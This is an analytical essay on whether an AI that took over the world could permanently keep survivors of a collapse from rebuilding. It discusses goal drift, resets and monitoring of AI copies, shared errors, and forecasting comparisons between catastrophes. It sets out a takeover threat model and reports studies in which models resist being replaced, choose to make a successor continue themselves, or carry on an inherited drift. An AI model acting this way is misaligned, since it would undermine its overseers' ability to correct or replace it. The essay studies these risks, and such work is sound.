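A worldwide disaster could destroy every site at once. Ord estimates about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. An AI that faced the same risk every century would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five million.

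Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilization to be much more resilient than a human one. Germs couldn't infect it. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but an AI could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the air cleared. It might also learn to deflect asteroids. Computer viruses could still arise by accident, but error correction would prevent most of the random mutations that let natural viruses evolve.

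A damaged AI would be less secure. One that depended on a single dam for power might not survive a long drought, and a severe solar storm would do more harm to electronics than to farmers.

### Keeping the same goals

Error correction can preserve a file exactly, but it can't stop an AI from changing as it learns. An AI watching survivors would have to learn about new tools and hiding places. In people, and perhaps in neural networks, goals are closely connected to habits and beliefs, so learning can change goals too. A gradual change in goals is called value drift.

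The meaning of a goal can also become unclear. An AI that aimed to stop people from building computers might have to decide whether a hall full of clerks calculating with abacuses counted as a computer.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting a stored copy of the original AI to judge such questions, since it wouldn't have had time to drift. The institution could start several copies, explain the situation to each in a different order, and distrust any answer that depended on the order. MacAskill compares restarting the original to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

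AIs doing everyday work could often return to a tested state. Suppose each day of learning has a 0.1 percent chance of changing an AI's goals. After ten years without a reset, the AI would have a 97 percent chance of having drifted. If it reset every night, its chance of having drifted would never rise above 0.1 percent.

For jobs that need longer experience, less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones, test them in simulated emergencies, and check their internal calculations for signs of disloyalty. If some argument kept changing the copies' goals, the institution could keep all its AIs away from it. The institution could even stop studying philosophy and new technology altogether.

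These precautions would make the AI slower to adapt. If it forgot each day's lessons, it wouldn't remember how survivors had hidden their previous furnace. It could pass on a written summary, but the copy that wrote the summary might already have drifted.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about preventing drift than about storing information or defeating rebels, because they can't show that they have identified every possible cause of drift. But they are "especially confident" that people with AGI could build a civilization that stayed stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up growth and invention. Lasting a trillion years would mean leaving the solar system and perhaps meeting aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable that long, and they would put the probability at no less than 20 percent. These estimates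 don't cover whether anyone will build such a society.

### Could a misaligned AI manage it?

The case for lasting stability assumes that somebody has learned to make AIs reliably pursue a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. This is a serious gap, because a takeover by a misaligned AI would mean that people had not learned to control an AI's goals, and the AI might not have learned to either. If it trained a more capable successor, the successor might pursue a different goal, just as the AI had pursued one its makers didn't share.

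The AI could avoid this danger by copying itself instead of training a successor. Its abilities would then stay the same for as long as it ruled, but they might be enough to control a world of farmers. It could also spend centuries testing a successor before giving it any power, because it would have no competitors. But a damaged AI might have to redesign itself in a hurry if its chips wore out and it could make only simpler ones.

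An AI would usually have a reason to protect its goals. If it wants to prevent recovery, giving up that goal would make recovery more likely. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an ideal agent that uses its current goals to judge changes to itself will make only changes that still serve those goals.

Real agents make mistakes, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that small mistakes can grow if an agent can rewrite itself freely. In their model, each choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one available. The agent can gain at most 1 per step, and it values each later step less by a factor γ. In the worst case, its loss after *t* steps is whichever of these is smaller:

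ε / γ^(*t* − 1) or 1 / (1 − γ)

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss could grow from 0.01 to the maximum of 100 in a little over 900 steps, and the agent would then achieve nothing it originally wanted. If γ were 0.9, the loss could reach its maximum of 10 in fewer than 70 steps, so impatience makes the problem worse. Agents whose only fault was imperfect knowledge didn't deteriorate over time. The model is pessimistic because it describes the worst case and leaves out anyone who could correct the agent.

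Several AIs might also share control after a takeover and then fight. Even copies of one AI could become rivals if each wanted power for itself. A war between them could destroy the machines that kept people from rebuilding, or it could kill the people. According to MacAskill, rival powers might avoid war if defence were much easier than attack, or if they jointly built an AI to enforce a treaty.

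Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't die. He also doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate part that learning couldn't affect. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

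Firms and nations are weak comparisons for an AI, because they keep replacing their members and can't bring back exact copies of their founders. Software rots largely because people change the machines and programs around it. An AI could avoid this by keeping its equipment the same, though that would be hard after a collapse had destroyed the factories that made that equipment. Hanson's point about aliens would not help survivors much, because they would need to recover long before then.

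### Faults that every copy shares

Majority voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided AI errors into bias, a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, which is random. Averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the bias. Averaging is also often impractical outside tests, because an AI can't undo a real-world action and try again.

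Voting would therefore protect an AI against one copy that drifted at random, but not against a flaw in all of them. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors matter. If the errors of *n* voters have a correlation of ρ, the voters are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

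Copies of present-day models can be much more alike than that. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies did no better. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones.

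More capable models may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. The more accurate models had more errors in common.

Faults shared by every copy of the AI could help survivors escape its control. If one drone failed to recognize a furnace behind a waterfall, every other drone might miss it too. But a shared fault could also make every copy attack people who posed no threat.

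### How stable are the goals of current AI systems?

Experiments on AI systems last minutes or weeks, so they provide only weak evidence about how these systems would behave over centuries. Still, newer models drift from their goals less than older ones. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift more when they had to adapt over long tasks and resist pressure to change course.

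Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and had to maximize profit while messages urged it to favour the environment instead. Over 30 steps, the newer models showed almost no drift. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

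A hostile AI that passed its records from one copy to the next might spread drift in the same way. It could prevent this by wiping the records at each reset, but it would then lose what it had learned about the survivors.

People can also gradually persuade an AI to abandon its goal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away goods, and the business went broke. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, so a hostile AI probably wouldn't give in to survivors as easily.

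Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random. They expect advanced AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. This suggests that an AI's rule might break down early. But an AI that had taken over the world and survived a collapse would already have shown more consistency than the models in these tests.

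An AI's idea of what it is could affect whether it accepts resets. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models to identify with different things, such as their goal or the running process. Models that identified with their goal agreed to let an identical copy replace them 95 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for models that identified with the running process. Copies that identify with their running process might therefore resist the resets meant to keep them loyal.

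Hao and Ho also asked the models how to set up a more capable successor. The original models chose to have it follow the human operator 96 percent of the time. Models trained to identify with their goal, their preferences or their model family chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 percent of cases. The models made these choices in written scenarios and could not carry them out.

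*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly against lasting AI goals. It claims that current AI has only preferences that it acquired, which are less persistent than an animal's values because AI doesn't produce its own components or evolve to survive independently. A self-sufficient AI would produce its own components, so the argument is weakest for the AIs most likely to outlast a collapse.

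### A simple model of recovery

A simple model can show how the AI's lifespan would affect survivors' chances. The rates are invented for illustration. Suppose that after an ordinary collapse, survivors have a 5 percent chance of recovering in any century and a 0.5 percent chance of dying out. Most centuries bring neither, but one of the two eventually happens. The chance that it is recovery is:

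0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005) ≈ 91%

Now suppose that an AI prevents all recovery for as long as it works. In each century it has a chance *f* of failing permanently, and the survivors have a chance *d* of dying out. To recover, people have to outlast the AI and then rebuild:

P(recovery) = *f* / (*f* + *d*) × 0.05 / 0.055

| Chance that the AI fails, per century | Recovery if people die out at 5% a century | Recovery if people die out at 0.5% a century |
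|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 61% |
| 5% | 45% | 83% |

To prevent human recovery, the AI would only have to keep control until the remaining people died out, which could take thousands of years rather than millions. If people had a 5 percent chance of dying out each century, they would last about 2,000 years on average. An AI with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each century would have a 98 percent chance of lasting that long, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

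If the AI kept people perfectly safe, *d* would be zero and their chance of eventual recovery would return to 91 percent. But with a 0.1 percent failure rate, they would wait an average of 100,000 years for the AI to fail.

The model assumes that the rates stay constant and that survivors return to their original odds of recovery as soon as the AI fails. An AI that had ruined the climate would leave them with worse odds. The model also treats the AI's failure and the survivors' extinction as unrelated, although a war that destroyed the AI might kill the survivors too. It leaves out recovery by another species.

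The constant failure rate is especially doubtful. An AI might be fragile at first and become sturdier as it built more sites. MacAskill describes a similar process, "lock-in escape velocity," in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, and then for 40 more. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of failing in its first century, and that chance halved every century, its chance of ever failing would be about 19 percent. Even if it kept people perfectly safe, they would then have only about a 17 percent chance of recovering.

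Nobody knows which failure rate is realistic. If 0.1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely, and people have a 5 percent chance of dying out each century, the chance of recovery is about 24 percent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case where the AI's failure rate is 5 percent.

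## How much does this change comparisons between global risks?

Two equally likely catastrophes can pose very different threats to the long-term future if people would probably recover from only one of them. To compare them, we also need the chance that each would be permanent if it happened. Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, *p* × (1 − *Q*), multiplies the chance of a catastrophe, *p*, by the chance that it would be permanent, 1 − *Q*. If a nuclear catastrophe were twice as likely as an AI catastrophe but only a tenth as likely to be permanent, AI would be five times as likely to cause a permanent loss.

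No catastrophe on this scale has ever happened, so nobody can measure 1 − *Q*. But forecasters have estimated something close to it.

### Estimates from a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as more than 10 percent of people dying within five years, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive. Dividing the second by the first gives roughly the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction.

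The AI medians below come from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the nuclear medians from the institute's post on nuclear risk, and the pathogen medians from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams. "Specialists" are experts on the risk in question.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
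| AI | Specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Specialists | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Specialists | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The specialists thought AI was 1.5 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe and 5.5 times as likely to cause extinction.

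The specialists on engineered pathogens don't fit the pattern, since their ratio is higher than the AI specialists' ratio. But there were only seven of them, compared with about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons. They also answered in a separate survey, because the institute worried that discussing the question might spread dangerous ideas. Williams suggests they may have been thinking of routes the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. If so, some of the extinction risk they estimated belongs under AI.

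All these ratios are fragile. Dividing one median by another doesn't give the typical forecaster's own ratio, and a catastrophe in the 2090s might lead to extinction only after 2100. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how people express them. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement of the results pointed out that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities.

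The participants who best predicted one another's forecasts gave estimates that imply lower ratios for AI. The institute rewarded this skill because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. Among the top fifth at this skill, the superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of about 5 percent and the AI specialists' about 8 percent. These participants tended to give lower estimates for every risk, so their AI ratio isn't directly comparable with everyone else's nuclear ratio. Nobody knows whether skill at predicting other people's opinions helps with predicting the distant future.

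The tournament's shorter-term questions don't show which group to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The experts also weren't a neutral sample, since about 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters.

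### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks a similar question in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019): if a catastrophe kills at least 10 percent of people, will the population fall by 95 percent or more? The combined forecast from 309 users is 30 percent for an AI catastrophe. The forecasts are 5 percent for a nuclear catastrophe and 7 percent for a biological one.

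The AI figure was 68 percent in an earlier version of the page, when 226 people had answered, and has since fallen by more than half. AI was well ahead of the other causes both times, but a figure that changes this much is a poor basis for precise comparisons.

Metaculus forecasters also give a 25 percent chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI, and a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe of any kind will reduce the population by 95 percent. Together with the 30 percent figure, these estimates imply that AI would cause a quarter of catastrophes but about three-quarters of the ones that kill nearly everyone (0.25 × 0.30 / 0.10). Different people answered each question, so the estimates may not be consistent with each other.

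A 95 percent loss would still leave about 400 million people. Metaculus has asked what would happen next, though far fewer people have answered:

- Extinction would follow within 20 years of a fall below 400 million with a probability of 29 percent, according to 44 forecasters.
- If it didn't, the population would return to 5 billion by the year 3000 with a probability of 61 percent, according to 31 forecasters.
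- Growing from fewer than 100 million people to a billion would take about 1,300 years, according to 56 forecasters.

The first two figures imply only about a 43 percent chance of returning to 5 billion by 3000. That is more pessimistic than Rodriguez's analysis, which judged extinction fairly unlikely even with 800,000 survivors. The forecasters may have assumed that whatever killed 95 percent of people would still be active, since AI accounts for most such cases in Metaculus's figures. But the questions don't separate AI from other causes, and the population can recover without people regaining control of their future.

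### A newer survey

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public again. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimate is 10 percent, compared with 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause.

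These results concern catastrophe, not extinction, so they can't update the tournament's ratios, but the two can be combined as an illustration. Suppose progress is rapid and AI accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points. If a quarter of AI catastrophes and 7 percent of other catastrophes ended in extinction, AI would cause two-thirds of catastrophes but nearly nine-tenths of extinctions.

Some of the experts rejected any clean division of catastrophes by cause. They thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

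### Why extinction is the wrong measure

Extinction forecasts leave out scenarios in which people survive but an AI stops them from rebuilding. They also count a pandemic that kills everyone as final, even if another species later builds a civilization. For both reasons, the tournament's ratios could understate the difference between an AI takeover and a pandemic.

However, many AI catastrophes wouldn't be takeovers. In 2026, the institute asked forecasters about smaller disasters that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They most often expected these to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Larger disasters of this kind might leave no adversary behind to prevent recovery. Suppose a third of AI catastrophes were takeovers, 70 percent of those ended in extinction, and only 2 percent of the rest did. The overall ratio would be about 25 percent,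 the same as the AI specialists', but it would greatly understate the danger of takeovers.

Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute describes a study that used a broader measure, counting both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified if, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. Eighty million farmers who each produced $1,000 a year would be well under the first limit. But if an AI's factories counted towards world output, the farmers' collapse might not qualify, even though the AI was preventing them from rebuilding.

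A 2023 survey of AI researchers came closer to the right question by asking about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The question covered only AI, so the answers don't show how AI compares with war or disease.

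### Ord's estimates and a second species

In 2020, Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, a ratio of 3 to 1. These estimates already leave out disasters from which humans recover. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discuss the figures with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

Those figures make no allowance for another species taking our place. If later species made good a share *a* of the AI cases and a share *b* of the pandemic cases, the ratio would become:

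3 × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

If a successor appeared in half the pandemic cases and none of the AI cases, the ratio would be 6 to 1. The one-half figure is only illustrative, though MacAskill thinks re-evolution is more likely than not if most other mammals survive. If the AI broke down early enough for a successor to appear in a quarter of the AI cases, the ratio would be 4.5 to 1. If that happened in half of them, the ratio would return to 3 to 1.

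Ord's estimates are too rough to support distinctions this fine. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes his warning that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude", and doubling a ratio changes it by less than an order of magnitude. Doubling is also a small change compared with the disagreement about AI risk. Ord's 10 percent is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction, though his estimate covers more outcomes and a slightly longer period.

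In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judges that the risk from climate change has since fallen, while the risk of nuclear war has risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. He adds that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed weak institutions but also led to better vaccine development, and that the public has become much more aware of the dangers of AI. These changes affect the chance of a catastrophe more than the chance that people could recover from one.

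### Would an AI civilization be a loss?

All these comparisons treat a permanent AI takeover as a permanent loss. MacAskill challenges this in his essay for Forethought. A pandemic that killed everyone might leave no civilization here at all, while an AI takeover would probably leave a growing AI civilization. To call the takeover a long-term loss, one therefore has to judge that civilization worse than a human one, not just think that some civilization is better than none.

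The answer can change the ranking. Let *v* be the value of the AI civilization relative to a human one, and suppose every AI case on Ord's figures produces such a civilization. Suppose also that another species, as good as ours, makes good half the pandemic cases. The expected losses then compare as follows:

| Value of the AI civilization (*v*) | Loss from AI : loss from pandemics |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than nothing) | 9 : 1 |
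| 0 (worthless) | 6 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 : 1 |
| 0.83 | 1 : 1 |
| 1 (as good as ours) | no long-term loss from AI |

On these assumptions, AI remains the larger risk unless its civilization would be worth more than about five-sixths of ours.

MacAskill suspects that most readers will think the AI civilization would be worse. One reason is that it would serve goals people reject, perhaps with no conscious beings to enjoy the results. Another is that a human civilization can argue about its mistakes and correct them, whereas an AI that had locked in its goals might repeat the same mistake across thousands of star systems.

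However, Greaves allows that some AIs might be conscious and live well. A future controlled by AI should also be compared with the futures people are likely to create, not with the best ones. MacAskill thinks human-directed futures probably vary greatly in value. He warns that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A future controlled by an indifferent AI could be better than one controlled by such a dictator.

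MacAskill also argues that if someone thinks it's hopeless to predict whether the long-term future would be better under American or Chinese dominance, they have no strong reason to be more confident about human rule compared with AI rule. They could reply that two human societies have far more in common with each other than either has with a misaligned AI. That makes it easier to say whether human or AI rule would be worse, but it doesn't show by how much.

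Even if the AIs lived well, a takeover could kill billions of people, and it would still be a disaster for anyone who values humanity in particular.

The challenge is weaker if the AI is damaged. An AI that spent centuries guarding one dam and bombing nearby workshops would prevent a human civilization without building one of its own. But an AI that weak would be the least likely to keep this up until recovery was impossible. The AIs most capable of making a collapse permanent are also the most likely to build something afterwards, so it is hard to avoid judging the value of what they would build.

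### When people recover but still lose

A collapse that AI didn't cause can also end in permanent loss. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild industry, develop advanced AI several centuries later and lose control of it. The war would have contributed to that loss if the rebuilt society handled AI worse than ours would have.

A collapse could make the later development of AI go worse. Survivors could rebuild under military rulers who distrusted one another and raced to develop AI. Old textbooks and stored models could help them build it before they had institutions to control it. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values in the US Constitution, which have lasted for over 250 years, might shape institutions that AI enforces. A collapse could end such traditions before they had that influence.

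Suppose that our civilization has a 10 percent chance of losing control to AI and a rebuilt one would have a 20 percent chance. If survivors had a 91 percent chance of recovering, as in the simple model of an ordinary collapse, the chance of permanent loss after a nuclear war would be:

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.20 ≈ 27%

The war would have raised the chance of permanent loss by 17 percentage points, almost twice the 9 percent chance that people never rebuild. A rebuilt society might instead be more careful because it remembered the disaster. If its risk from AI were only 5 percent, the total chance of permanent loss would be about 14 percent, still above the original 10 percent.
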